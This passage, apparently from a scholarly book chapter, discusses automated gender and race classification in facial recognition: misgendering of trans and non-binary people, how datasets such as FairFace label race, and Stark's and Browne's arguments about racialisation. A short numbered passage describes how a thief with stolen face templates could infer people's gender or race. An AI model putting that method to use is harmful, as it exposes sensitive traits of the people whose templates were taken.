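The figure for papers that treat gender as binary is the most reliable, because a paper that sorts every face into one of two categories does so whatever its authors believe. The figure for papers that treat gender as immutable needed more interpretation. One paper said of a photograph tagged as female, "we suspect it is a man in a wig", and it is fair to conclude that its authors had not considered that the person might be trans. Keyes also counts a paper that lists gender, age and race as "biological traits", which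 is weaker evidence because a biological trait can still change, as age does.

In a follow-up, *From language to algorithm*, Thieme, Saunders and Ferreira (2024) examined 50 papers from 2010 to 2020, with two people coding each one. Only seven considered trans or non-binary people. A random sample of the field would probably have contained even fewer, since the search terms included "trans" and "non-binary". The seven papers tended to reduce gender transition to hormone treatment or to treat it as a deception that software should detect.

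### What the products recognised

Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, tested commercial products against people's own descriptions of themselves. They gathered 2,450 Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags, and treated the hashtag as the ground truth. The conditions were easy for the software, because they kept only clear, unfiltered pictures of a single face, with at least three quarters of it visible. Four services returned a gender, and this is the percentage each got right:

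| Service | Trans men | Trans women | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 61.7 | 90.6 | 95.4 | 99.4 |
| Clarifai | 76.0 | 77.4 | 98.3 | 95.1 |
| IBM | 71.4 | 94.3 | 97.4 | 98.6 |
| Microsoft | 72.8 | 87.1 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| Average | 70.5 | 87.3 | 97.6 | 98.3 |

The people tagged #man and #woman were presumably mostly cisgender, although Scheuerman and colleagues note that some may have been trans. The services classified about 98 per cent of them correctly. Amazon's misclassified 134 of the 350 trans men, or 38 per cent.

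The other three hashtags were #nonbinary, #agender and #genderqueer. Every service had exactly two labels, so its accuracy on these 1,050 photographs was necessarily zero. Over all seven groups, the average service was right about half the time. A two-label classifier that never misjudged a man or a woman could have reached only four sevenths, or 57 per cent. Non-binary people make up a far larger share of this collection than of the population, but the services' accuracy on photographs of them would be zero in any collection.

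For trans men and women, the services' labels match identity much more often than they match sex recorded at birth. A vendor therefore could not defend the results by saying that its product estimates sex and should not be scored against an identity hashtag. The services labelled 70.5 per cent of the trans men male, although nearly all trans men have "female" on their birth certificates. Scored against sex recorded at birth, the services would be wrong about roughly 70 per cent of the trans men and 87 per cent of the trans women.

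The services probably came closest to classifying perceived gender, but they did not agree on that either. Amazon's service labelled a person in a "not cis" T-shirt female, while the other three labelled the same person male. It also labelled a shirtless trans man female, although his chest showed surgical scars and the other three labelled him male. Clarifai specified what it was classifying by calling its category "gender appearance" and using the labels "masculine" and "feminine". According to Quaresmini and Zanotti, companies typically do not document whether their tools classify sex or gender identity.

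### How people take a wrong label

In *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*, Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018) interviewed 13 trans people, three of them technologists, about uses of gender recognition such as marketing, security and robots. Seven thought it would be worse to be misgendered by a machine than by a person, three thought it would be the same, and three thought it would be better.

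Some of the seven feared that a computer's label would look objective. One man said a "more precise mathematical analysis" of his face would make the mistake more painful. Others said they could correct a person but might never learn how a machine had labelled them. The people who preferred a machine's mistake to a person's took it less personally. One said she would think "this machine is stupid" and blame its designers.

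None of the 13 people interviewed could think of a way the software would benefit the people it labeled. Several rejected the idea of reading gender from appearance at all, and one technologist said that adding categories would not help. When asked how technology should handle gender, another said it should "just ask".

These were reactions to imagined scenarios, and we can't tell from 13 volunteers how common each view is among trans people. Their disagreement is still a reason not to assume that everyone experiences an automated mistake in the same way. Some trans people might welcome a correct label. Scheuerman and colleagues describe a trans woman who wrote about her distress over her body beneath a smiling selfie. The services labelled her as female, and the researchers suggest that she might have found this affirming.

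### What newer models can do

Those products are gone, but a general model that accepts images and text can label gender whenever a user asks, and its reported overall accuracy is high. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026), gender was the easiest of the visual tasks. Google's Gemini labelled 97.5 per cent of one set of images correctly, and all the other models except Phi consistently scored above 92 per cent. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) trained small classifiers on the numbers that such models compute from a face. For most of the models, the resulting labels matched about 99.9 per cent of the gender annotations in a collection called AgeDB.

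A high overall score shows little about how accurately a model labels trans people. If one face in a hundred belonged to a trans person, a model could mislabel every one of them and still score 99 per cent. The score shows nothing about non-binary people if the test has no label for them. *FaceXBench* (2025), a set of test questions about faces, includes a question about the gender of the person in a picture, with the options "Male", "Female", "Both" and "None of the above".

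Newer models can read a slogan on a T-shirt or the pronouns in a caption, which could help them label gender correctly. The gender classifiers of 2019 did not use this information. But a model that gets the right answer this way is using what the person has said about themselves rather than their face.

When a picture contains no evidence of gender, a model that must choose one has to rely on something else. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested four openly available models on generated pictures of faceless or obscured figures in 15 occupations, from firefighter to florist. A human checker had removed any pictures with visible signs of gender, and the models were made to label each figure male or female. As the title states, the models suppressed their internal representations of women. No label could have been correct, since the figures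 were not real people and the pictures gave no cues, so a tester cannot judge a model by its accuracy here but can check whether its labels lean towards one gender.

### More trans faces

The obvious fix is to add more images of trans people to the training data, as Microsoft did for Black women. Pennisi (2024), in *Operationalization of (Trans)gender in Facial Recognition Systems*, grants that many experts see no need for gender recognition, but argues that better ways of collecting images could make it more accurate and inclusive. Keyes concedes that researchers have already built systems that include trans people and that, "strictly speaking, they succeeded".

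More photographs would probably reduce the errors on trans men, whom the products of 2019 mislabelled more often than trans women. They cannot remove all the errors if the target is identity, because people who look alike may have different genders. For any given appearance,

lowest possible error = 1 − share of the most common gender among people who look like that

Suppose 100 people look so similar in photographs that no system could separate them by gender, and 90 are women, seven are men and three are non-binary. The most accurate policy is to label them all as women, which mislabels ten of them. Extra training data will make the 90 per cent estimate more precise, but it will not show which ten people are not women.

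All ten errors fall on the men and the non-binary people, so the most accurate system is also biased. To equalize error rates for these faces, a developer would have to assign the three labels at random with equal probability, which would mislabel two thirds of every group. This is a more serious problem for the second premise of the sufficiency argument than any in face matching, where a sharper picture or a better network can usually tell two people apart.

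A network trained on the data could also learn how trans people's faces differ from other faces and use those differences to identify trans people. Scheuerman and colleagues warn developers to weigh that risk before they try to be inclusive.

### A third label

Adding "non-binary" to the list of labels would make a correct answer possible for more people, but the system would have to recognise non-binary people by their appearance. Some non-binary people feel that they belong to several genders, some move between genders and some have none, and they share no particular appearance. A network trained on their photographs might learn to detect a fashion. Quaresmini and Zanotti mention image generators that often give non-binary people purple hair. They add that some people reject all such labels, so no list will ever contain the right one for everybody.

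An "unclear" label is easier to defend, because it describes the photograph and makes no claim about the person. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), three models labelled 3 million image regions from a large collection of web pictures as "male", "female", "mixed" if both were present, or "unclear" if there was no person or no recognisable cues. All three models labelled 735,713 regions "unclear", about a quarter of the total. They disagreed on about 27 per cent, so the label for those regions depended on which model was used.

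Letting a system abstain prevents some wrong labels, but it doesn't provide a correct label for non-binary people. Many of them look like men or women to strangers, and a system that relies on the same cues will label them that way. Combining different kinds of doubt under one label also causes problems. Dong and Wang criticise a study of films that used "androgynous" both when the model was uncertain and when a shot included people of several genders. The label therefore gave no information about androgynous characters.

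### Confidence scores

Many systems return a score with each label, which a customer could use to discard doubtful labels. Clarifai's service scored one picture of a young woman beside a statue 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. A developer who saw only the label "female" would not have known that the two scores were almost equal.

Discarding labels that score below, say, 0.9 would catch that case but miss high-scoring mistakes. The same service misclassified the woman with a ponytail and a leather jacket with a score of 0.951. In a two-label system, the winning score can never fall below 0.5, because the two scores add up to one. A non-binary person may therefore get a high score for one label even though neither describes them.

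If the scores are reliable, about 95 of every 100 faces with a score of 0.95 for "woman" had that label in the data. The score doesn't mean that someone is 95 per cent a woman. It can help someone count the women in a crowd, but it doesn't help them decide what to call any one person in it.

### Letting people correct the label

Quaresmini and Zanotti start from the fact that people misgender one another too, and that the decent response is to accept a correction. Their proposed system works as follows:

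1. A neural network classifies the user's face and displays the result.
2. The user has five seconds to type "man", "woman" or "non-binary".
3. If the user types one of these, the system adopts it.
4. If the user leaves the box blank or runs out of time, the system confirms its own prediction.

The user has the final say on the label, which no amount of extra training data would achieve. The system is still a preliminary prototype. Its training data had only two gender labels, so it never predicts "non-binary" on its own, although it might learn to if enough users agreed to contribute their photographs and corrections.

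Some of the details fit badly with the aim. Silence counts as agreement, so a user who looks away for five seconds keeps the wrong label. The published procedure also returns the original prediction if the user types anything that is not on the list, which means that someone who enters "agender" could remain a woman in the system's records. The authors say that developers can extend the list, and they expect any list to go out of date. They express the usefulness of such a system over time as

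U(t) ∝ A(t) / L(t)

where A is accuracy and L is how incomplete the labels have become. A system could thus grow more accurate and less useful at once, if people's ways of describing themselves changed faster than the labels. Nobody has yet tested this relationship.

To stop people from lying for gain, Quaresmini and Zanotti would allow gender recognition only where the label gives people neither access to a service nor an advantage. This restriction also excludes most cases where a wrong label would do practical harm. The remaining uses are mostly personalisation, such as an online shop that opens at the women's section. In practice the procedure would need a phone and a cooperative user, so it could not help a passer-by whom an advertising screen had labelled.

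The paper raises the natural objection that a company could simply ask users their gender. Asking takes one step instead of two, needs no photograph, and does not begin by showing some users the wrong answer. The proposal improves on a system that labels people and gives them no say, but a company that is already interacting with a user could do without the camera.

### The case for estimating gender

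A defender of gender recognition can accept much of this. Sex has visible effects on bone structure and hair, and it matches most people's gender identity. A system that labels 98 out of 100 faces correctly is clearly detecting a real pattern. A few errors may not matter if a researcher only wants an approximate count of male and female customers, and gender can still be estimated even though sex does not determine it for everyone.

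That seems right, and it is evidence against the claim that gender recognition detects nothing. But the software also uses cues other than the body. Hairstyle appears to play a large part even in systems designed to analyse faces, according to Quaresmini and Zanotti. Dong and Wang cite an experiment in which features such as background colour predicted gender even after researchers had removed the person from the picture. People who really need to know someone's sex, such as doctors, most need a reliable estimate in unusual cases, where the estimate is weakest.

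Other customers may not need to know a person's sex or gender. A cosmetics advertiser would do better to look for make-up, as Scheuerman and colleagues suggest, since that would include men who wear it and leave out women who don't.

The defender can also point out that people infer each other's gender all the time, usually without complaint, and ask why software should have to meet a higher standard. A machine could make fewer mistakes than people do. In a survey that Quaresmini and Zanotti report, 59 per cent of non-binary respondents said that others misgendered them daily, as did 25 per cent of trans respondents who identified as men or women.

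A wrong label is harder to correct when software assigns it than when a person does. A shop assistant who calls a woman "sir" can apologise and remember, but she may never learn that a camera has labelled her male. A developer's decision about where to divide men from women also applies to every face the product analyses until the developer changes it. These are good reasons to let people inspect and correct a label, but they don't show that every automated guess is worse than a human one, and not all of Hamidi's interviewees thought so.

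### Estimates for groups

Inequality is hard to expose without knowing who belongs to which group, and records often omit this information. The law has prevented many American lenders from collecting their customers' race and sex. In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated borrowers' race instead, and used the estimates to detect racial disparities in car loans. Estimates of gender could help expose gender disparities in the same way.

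In August 2026 Dong and Wang tried to reconcile this use with the objections to gender recognition. They call a prediction invalid if it does not measure what the researcher wants to know, and illegitimate if it restricts people's capacity to determine their own gender. They hold that every prediction of gender, even a correct one, restricts this capacity to some degree because it puts an outsider's judgement ahead of the person's own. They therefore reject predictions about individuals, but would sometimes allow imputation, or filling in missing data, to describe a group or audit an institution.

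For Dong and Wang, imputing gender is still illegitimate, but it may give a valid measurement if what it estimates fits the kind of discrimination under study. Recruiters who look at applicants' photographs online can discriminate only by the gender they perceive, so an estimate of perceived gender may measure that discrimination better than the applicants' own answers would. For a study of wages, Dong and Wang would use self-reported identity, and they consider guesses from photographs invalid.

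The method of counting matters too. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of the 100 characters in a set of films viewers would take for women, and a system gives every one of them a score of 0.6 for "woman". Turning each score into a label produces 100 women. Adding up the scores,

estimated number of women = p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀₀ = 60

gives the right total, provided that about 60 of every 100 faces with that score do look like women to viewers. The researcher reaches it without declaring any particular character to be a woman. The proviso needs checking on each new set of pictures, because scores that were reliable for passport photographs may be unreliable for film stills.

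Dong and Wang require that the estimate bring a benefit researchers cannot get by other reasonable means, such as linking records to people's own answers, and that it use the narrowest target that serves the purpose. Analysis of films may not meet these conditions, because audiences also judge a character by voice and dialogue, and researchers could identify the actors and look up their biographies. Dong and Wang suggest, with some unease, using face matching to identify the actors, and think this would probably give more valid results than guessing gender from frames.

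They use "illegitimate" very broadly. They apply it even to labels on computer-generated portraits, where there is nobody to misgender, because the labels still reinforce ideas about how men and women look. Since the word applies to every case, only the conditions they set can separate the acceptable cases from the rest. Those conditions are sensible even for a reader who thinks some guesses about gender are innocent.

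The gain goes mainly to people who suffer because others see them as women, including many trans women, and non-binary people whom a harasser takes for women. A system with two labels can't measure discrimination against people for being trans or non-binary, because it counts non-binary people as men or women, and a larger sample doesn't separate them. Dong and Wang acknowledge this limitation and call for other methods to measure such discrimination.

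## Racial categories in face data and face matching

Almost every gender classifier uses the same two labels, but developers who label race have never agreed on a list. One well-known collection of faces has five racial codes, another has seven, and a third has only "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". This matters to the sufficiency argument because developers must decide who belongs to each racial group before they can equalise error rates between them. Stark argues that face matching also imposes race on people, even though the software reports only how alike two faces are.

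### Why faces have no racial boundaries

Calling race a social category means that people made up the groups and decide who belongs to them, by rules that differ between countries and change over time. The US census, for instance, has repeatedly redrawn its racial categories as politics and society changed. Ancestry can still be visible, because skin colour and average nose width vary between regions of the world. Some genes vary by region too. Stark quotes a statement in which more than 60 academics accept that genes vary with geography but deny that the variation can "map precisely onto ever changing socially defined racial groups". He thinks the same is true of faces.

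It is hard to decide where to draw the boundaries between racial categories. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, use the label "Indian" as an example. If it means people from India, then race depends on a border that politicians drew when they partitioned a colonial empire. If it means everyone in South Asia, the region has even more borders with people who look alike on both sides. Some people in north-east India have features that are more common in East Asia. A labeller who went by geography would call them South Asian, while one who went by appearance might call them East Asian, even though both saw the same face clearly. A list that allows only one race per face has no correct category for someone with one Korean and one Nigerian parent.

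Labellers also rely on more than the face. Khan and Fu cite research in which observers judged race partly by signs of education, which clothes or the background of a photo can suggest. The research also found that observers' own identities affected how they classified others.

### How a dataset draws the boundaries

People who build a face dataset with race labels have to decide which category each face belongs in. Each file name in UTKFace, a collection of over 20,000 photographs from the internet, lists age, gender and race. Race is coded as a number from 0 to 4, for White, Black, Asian, Indian or "Others", which includes Hispanic, Latino and Middle Eastern people. According to AICIP, the research group that distributes the collection, an algorithm estimated the "ground truth" for race and one human annotator checked it. A race classifier's accuracy on UTKFace therefore measures how often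 it matches labels produced by another program and checked by one person.

Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, took more trouble. They wanted a collection that was not mostly white, and gathered 108,501 photographs, chiefly from Flickr. They recognised that race "is not a discrete concept" and started from the categories of the US Census Bureau. They then made three changes:

- They counted Latino as a race that can be judged from the face, although others often treat it as an ethnicity.
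- They separated Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people, because these groups "look clearly distinct".
- They dropped Pacific Islanders and Native Americans, because they had found very few photographs of them.

That left seven races. A classifier trained on them will give a Native American one of the seven.

Three paid workers labelled each photograph, and if at least two agreed, their answer became the ground truth. If all three differed, three more workers tried, and Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded the photograph if they did not agree either. This procedure can turn a real division of opinion into a single label. Suppose half of all workers would call a certain face Latino, 30 per cent would call it Middle Eastern and 20 per cent would call it White. The chance that three workers all differ is

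6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.18

If the second round follows the same rule, the face will enter the dataset as Latino about 59 per cent of the time, enter under one of the other two labels about 38 per cent of the time, and be thrown out the remaining 3 per cent. A user of the dataset cannot tell whether everybody agreed on the label.

Most dataset makers explain less than this. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, examined the documentation of 92 image databases that researchers used for facial analysis. In 33 of them, each photograph had a gender label, and in 15 of those 33, it also had a label for race or skin colour.

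| | Gender labels | Race labels |
|---|---|---|
| Databases that label each photograph | 33 | 15 |
| Explain how people assigned the labels | 4 | 6 |
| Also give a source for the categories | 2 | 3 |

The same documents often described lighting, image quality and camera angles in detail. Scheuerman and colleagues conclude that the makers treated race and gender as obvious, apolitical facts. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, which is no longer available, used the categories "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid", which its makers described as all the major races in the world.

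MORPH, a database built from official photographs, included 33 people whose recorded race differed from one photograph to another. Apparently without asking these people, its makers gave some of them the race that appeared most often and decided others by looking at the pictures until the team agreed. Where they could not guess, they wrote "Other".

FairFace's racial categories are still in use. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) audits how models that handle both images and text associate faces with medical jobs. It uses FairFace because the dataset is balanced, and describes its detailed racial categories as "especially valuable".

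### Four datasets with the same four races

Khan and Fu tested whether datasets that use the same names for races mean the same thing by them. They took four collections designed for work on fairness, including FairFace, and reduced the labels to Black, White, Asian and Indian. They trained one classifier on each collection and tried it on all four. The idea is that a classifier picks up the labellers' rules, so that one trained on BFW can show how BFW's labellers would probably have sorted the faces in FairFace. These are the percentages of faces on which each classifier's output matched the dataset's label:

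| Trained on | Tested on BFW | Tested on FairFace | Tested on LAOFIW | Tested on RFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3 | 64.1 | 71.4 | 81.1 |
| FairFace | 77.9 | 85.7 | 78.2 | 87.0 |
| LAOFIW | 83.0 | 64.4 | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| RFW | 89.5 | 74.8 | 78.1 | 93.0 |

The classifier trained on BFW assigned more than a third of the faces in FairFace a different race from FairFace's own label. Random guessing among four equally common labels would match only 25 per cent of the time, so the datasets still have a good deal in common.

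The mismatch might mean that the labellers followed different rules, or only that BFW, which has 800 people in it, contains nobody who looks like many of the people in FairFace. To find out, Khan and Fu cut each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. Except for LAOFIW, three classifiers from one dataset agreed with each other more than classifiers from different datasets did, even though each had seen only a third as many faces. Khan and Fu take this as evidence of conflicting rules. I would be a little more cautious than that

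Three parts of one dataset also share its gaps, and classifiers with the same gaps may make the same mistakes about unfamiliar faces. Both causes probably contribute.

To compare agreement between races, Khan and Fu used a score called Fleiss' kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If pairs of classifiers agreed on 80 per cent of faces and chance alone would give 25 per cent, κ would be 0.55/0.75, or about 0.73. Agreement was highest on faces that the datasets labelled Black, at 0.78, and lowest on those labelled White, at 0.615. The classifiers gave some people conflicting labels in photograph after photograph, rather than disagreeing at random over blurred or badly lit pictures.

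One might conclude that Black people are easier to classify. Khan and Fu suspected instead that the datasets contained a narrow range of Black faces, so they collected photographs of two ethnic groups from each part of the world and measured agreement again:

| Region | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
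| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |
| East and South-East Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |

Each group had only 27 to 49 photographs, so the figures are rough. The gap is large in every region, though, and it fits the suspicion that each label stands for a stereotype. The classifiers were also most likely to agree that a person was White if the person was blond.

A stereotyped racial category can hide the errors that debiasing should remove. Suppose a test set has 1,000 faces labelled Black, of which 950 fit the stereotype and 50 do not. If a system makes errors on 1 per cent of the first group and 21 per cent of the second, its overall error rate for Black faces is 2 per cent. If its error rate for White faces is also 2 per cent, a tester will report that it has no racial bias. Splitting the category would expose the problem, but only if the test set included more specific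 labels, such as which faces were Ethiopian.

### What a high score for race shows

A classifier can learn any boundary that labellers apply consistently. If they called everyone over 180 centimetres "tall" and everyone else "short", a program given each person's height would score 100 per cent, even though the cutoff is arbitrary. A score of 93 per cent on RFW likewise shows that a network can predict RFW's labels from patterns in the faces. It is not evidence that there are four races, or that the people photographed would describe themselves in those terms.

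The way Kärkkäinen and Joo built the test may also account for some of the score. They discarded faces on which the labellers disagreed, which removed many of the hardest cases. They also trained a model on their first set of labels and rechecked by hand the photographs where its prediction differed from the label. This must have caught careless mistakes, but labels that matched the model's predictions got less scrutiny.

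The labels can still be useful. Khan and Fu report other researchers' argument that fairness work cannot ignore race, because people are affected by what race others believe they are. A label that records the race strangers perceive is a reasonable measure for studying how strangers treat people, much as perceived gender was for studying recruiters who look at applicants' photographs. Rough categories can also help reduce errors. When Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a gender classifier on FairFace, its accuracy on new photographs differed by less than one percentage point between white and non-white faces, while the classifiers they trained on older datasets did markedly worse on non-white faces.

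The harm is more likely when someone applies the label to an individual and treats it as a fact about that person's body. Leslie (2020), in *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies*, warns that unstable, subjective categories in datasets can lead to forms of scientific racism. Kärkkäinen and Joo wrote in 2019 that most commercial services had stopped offering a race classifier after embarrassing mistakes such as Google Photos labelling Black people as gorillas.

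### Stark's argument about face matching

A company could avoid racial labels by selling only matching software. Stark's objection to attaching numbers to faces would still apply. In steps, his argument is roughly this:

1. Facial recognition software reduces each face to a schematic set of numbers and compares it with others.
2. For several hundred years, scientists and officials have defined race, and made it visible, by reducing people to signs that they could record and compare.
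3. Software that reduces faces to numbers therefore racialises people as well, meaning that it helps to produce racial groups and give them significance, however accurate it is and whatever its makers intend.

He concludes that facial recognition would tend to make even a society without racism racist, and that it worsens racism in societies where it already exists.

Stark (2018), in *Facial recognition, emotion and race in animated social media*, criticised how facial recognition in consumer products sorts faces into racial identities. His 2019 essay gives examples such as FaceApp, which offered a "Hot" filter that lightened people's skin and later filters named "Asian, Black, Caucasian and Indian". These are good examples of racist design, but they give little support to the claim about matching, since the designers chose the racial categories and the lighter skin, which measuring a face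 did not require.

### Browne's digital epidermalization

Stark draws on Simone Browne, who studies surveillance and Black life, to link measuring bodies with making races. Browne took her idea from Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist and anti-colonial writer from Martinique. Fanon described riding a train in France, where white passengers left two or three seats free around him and their stares turned him into an object. He called this experience epidermalization. Browne explains it as "the imposition of race on the body" in *Introduction, and Other Dark Matters*, which opens her 2015 book *Dark Matters*.

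Digital epidermalization is the same imposition carried out through technology. In *Digital Epidermalization*, Browne (2010) applied the idea to identity documents and biometrics, the practice of identifying people by their bodies. One of her cases was a Canadian citizen whom American immigration officials removed to India in 2003.

*Dark Matters* places such technology in a much longer history. The book treats the branding of enslaved people as an early form of biometrics and discusses the *Book of Negroes*, a 1783 register in which the British military recorded the appearance of some 3,000 formerly enslaved people leaving New York. Like facial recognition, these practices sort people into groups and attach consequences to the sorting. Greene, in *Digital Dark Matters*, a review of the book, cautions that the point is not to trace a direct line of technical development from branding irons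 to facial recognition. The register also complicates this history, because people fought to be in it. An entry could mean passage to freedom, and those left out risked being returned to slavery.

Browne also argues that biometric systems take white bodies as their standard, which she calls "prototypical whiteness". Leslie's account gives this some support. He describes how manufacturers made photographic film to capture light skin best, a preference that carried over into digital cameras and then into facial recognition. However, developers could in principle correct a poor standard with better cameras and training data, so this part of Browne's argument supports debiasing.

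Stark makes a stronger claim than Browne. He writes that systems for classifying bodies through data are "inevitably and always" a means of defining race, and attributes the observation to Browne and other scholars. In her introduction, Browne defines racializing surveillance as surveillance that hardens boundaries along racial lines, with results that are "often" discriminatory and violent, and she adds that this is not the entire story of surveillance. Under her definition, one has to examine a particular practice to know whether it racializes people. Stark's argument requires that every system that turns a face into numbers does so.

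### Measuring, comparing and ranking

Matching software does reduce faces to comparable numbers. Stark adds that one cannot separate this from "ordering, and ranking", and a search does rank faces by their similarity to the photograph the officer supplied. But the order changes with every search, whereas a racial hierarchy always puts the same people at the bottom. A man who comes first when police look for one suspect may come last when they look for another, and his position does not measure his worth. A similarity score contains no judgement about groups, so somebody would have to add one to turn a search ranking into a racial hierarchy.

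The historical claim is also well supported. Scheuerman and colleagues describe how officials in apartheid South Africa and the killers in the Rwandan genocide relied on supposed differences in head shape. Heynen (2020), in *Biometric Aesthetics*, argues that today's biometric scientists share the nineteenth-century wish to make bodies legible by turning them into data. He applies this even to IBM's Diversity in Faces, a dataset meant to make facial recognition fairer, which described people by skin colour and skull and facial proportions rather than race.

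The history cannot establish that every numerical description of a face racialises someone. Opticians, for example, measure the distance between people's eyes to fit their glasses. Stark himself says that all racism involves stripping away context to focus on particular elements of a person, but that not everything that does so is racist. Finding this feature in face matching is therefore compatible with racism but does not prove it.

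If measuring and comparing bodies is enough to racialise people, fingerprinting must do it too, because police turn fingerprints into numerical patterns and search for the closest match. Stark could accept this. Maguire, in *Biopower, racialization and new security technology*, traces a long connection between biometrics and racialisation that begins with fingerprinting in the colonies. But a colonial government could racialise people by deciding whom to fingerprint and what to do with the records, without finding race in the fingerprints themselves, so the colonial example supports an argument about how governments use a measurement rather than about the measurement itself.

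A better reply in Stark's defense is that faces differ from fingerprints. People read race from faces, and matching software responds to some of the same features.

### Race and gender inside a template

Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, compared five commercial face matchers with a commercial iris recognition system. They obtained more than 21 million similarity scores from photographs of 333 volunteers, who had stated their own race and gender. All five face matchers gave higher scores to pairs of strangers who shared a race and gender than to pairs who did not. The iris system showed no such effect, probably because the texture of an iris forms largely by chance as the eye develops.

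Howard and colleagues then worked out how much of the variation in scores this explained. They broke each system's scores down into 333 independent patterns and asked, for every pattern, how far it separated people by race and gender. The total is

demographic share = Σ (pattern's share of all variation) × (part of the pattern that lies between groups)

A pattern that made up 20 per cent of the variation, half of it between groups, would add 10 percentage points to the total. The total averaged 10 per cent for the face matchers, ranging from 6 to 14, and was under 2 per cent for the iris system. Most of what a face matcher uses to tell people apart therefore has nothing to do with race or gender, which counts against the view that matching is basically a way of sorting people by race.

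Ten per cent can still matter a great deal, because false positives come from the few pairs with unusually high scores. In the earlier bell-curve model, a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups' average scores led to a sevenfold gap in false positives at the strict threshold. If the two groups are the same size, that difference accounts for only about 6 per cent of the overall variation in scores.

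These matchers date from 2019, and the US Department of Homeland Security, which sponsored the work and employed one of its authors, has an interest in the technology. The findings hardly flatter it, though, and a separate line of research points the same way. Dhar, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *PASS*, start from evidence that networks trained only to recognise individuals also encode race, gender and age in their templates. They describe how someone who stole a database of templates could recover a person's gender without ever seeing a photograph:

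1. The thief obtains the network that produced the templates and runs it on other photographs, which already have gender labels.
2. The thief trains a small classifier to predict those labels from the new templates.
3. The thief applies the classifier to the stolen templates.

The same method would work for race. A match score does not include a person's group, but the operator of a matching system holds information from which that group can be worked out later. A police force that bought software to identify individuals could therefore sort its whole database by race without taking another picture.

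Even so, the template does not contain a race in the sense that Stark's argument requires. It contains traces of features such as skin colour and bone structure, and the thief needs labels from elsewhere to classify these as "Black" or "Latino". The thief would find five races in the database using UTKFace's labels and seven using FairFace's.

Developers can also remove some of this information, which counts against the word "inevitably". Dhar and colleagues trained a small model to transform existing templates. The training rewarded it for keeping people identifiable and penalised it whenever a set of classifiers could still predict gender or skin tone. They score the result as

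(share of the bias removed) − (share of the true matches lost)

If the gap between men and women in the share of true matches found halved from four percentage points to two, while the overall share fell by a tenth, from 90 per cent to 81 per cent, the score would be 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Under this formula, a 10 per cent cut in bias offsets a 10 per cent loss of matches, which a user might not accept. On a standard set of test photographs, the method did better than earlier ones at reducing the gaps while keeping accuracy high. These gaps were in missed matches, so the result does not contradict the earlier point that blinding a network would do little about false positives between people of the same group.

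Racial information is hard to remove completely because it helps to identify people. When Howard and colleagues recalculated the scores without the patterns that clustered by race and gender, strangers from the same group scored as less similar, but the system also became worse at telling true matches from false ones. They concluded that systems could match faces on features unrelated to race and gender, with some loss of accuracy, but that commercial developers were not doing this.

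### Phones and police searches

Stark's conclusion hardly applies to unlocking a phone. The owner chose to store the template, and the comparison does not sort anyone into a group or lead to different treatment. The traces of race in the template matter if somebody extracts them, which is a reason to keep it secure. If the phone recognises Black and white owners equally well, the comparison itself seems to wrong nobody. A stranger whom the phone mistakes for its owner would probably share the owner's race and gender, but siblings pose a similar risk and nobody calls that discrimination.

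Stark makes two further arguments about phones. He thinks that amusing features, such as animated characters that copy the user's expressions, accustom people to facial recognition and so help it spread. He also asks why anyone should accept an invasive technology when other ways of proving identity work just as well. Both are reasonable grounds for using a passcode. But they depend on what the technology leads to elsewhere and on how its drawbacks compare with its benefits, whereas a system that was irredeemably discriminatory in itself would be objectionable regardless of either.

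His conclusion is stronger for police searches. When software wrongly matches a suspect to a stranger, the stranger is likely to share the suspect's race and gender, so suspicion of one Black man falls mostly on other Black men. Fingerprint errors need not follow this pattern. Howard and colleagues mention a lawyer in Oregon whose prints were wrongly matched to those of an Algerian man living in France. A man whom police stop because software matched his face to that of another man of his race experiences something close to what Fanon described, even if the system contains no racial labels.

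But that harm comes from false matches and would shrink as they became rarer. Stark needs a harm that would remain even with perfect accuracy, and the candidate list may provide one. Suppose an officer asks for the 20 most similar faces and the database has one photograph of the culprit. A perfect system will list the culprit first, followed by 19 innocent people chosen largely for their resemblance to him, most of them probably of his race and gender. A strict similarity setting would remove most of them, so even this harm depends on how police set up the search.

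The police also decide whose photographs go into the database, which searches to run and what to do about the results. Where those decisions follow racial lines, a matching system fits Browne's definition of racializing surveillance even if it never confuses two people. Her definition applies to fewer systems than Stark's argument does, but it can be checked against what a police force does. It also explains why a police search might still be discriminatory when error rates are equal, even if face matching on a phone would then be harmless.

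## How a correct label could reinforce oppression

Critics often say that labelling people by machine reinforces oppressive categories, and would do so even if every label were correct. If they are right, the third premise of the sufficiency argument fails for facial classification, because a developer could remove every error and leave the harm in place. But "reinforces" can stand for at least four causal claims, which need different evidence:

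| Mechanism | Causal claim | Does it need a wrong label? |
|---|---|---|
| Making a category look natural | Seeing machines sort people leads the public to think the category is a fixed fact about bodies, and to treat people accordingly | No, and correct labels may be more persuasive |
| Making people adapt | People learn how a system classifies them and change their looks, behaviour or view of themselves to fit | No, though a rejection gives people more reason to adapt |
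| Enforcing a boundary | The label decides who gets in, so an operator can apply a rule to far more people | No, if the rule itself is unjust |
| Denying recognition | A label that conflicts with who someone is damages that person's self-respect or self-esteem | Sometimes, because a label can fit the developer's definition and still conflict with the person's identity |

### Making a category look natural

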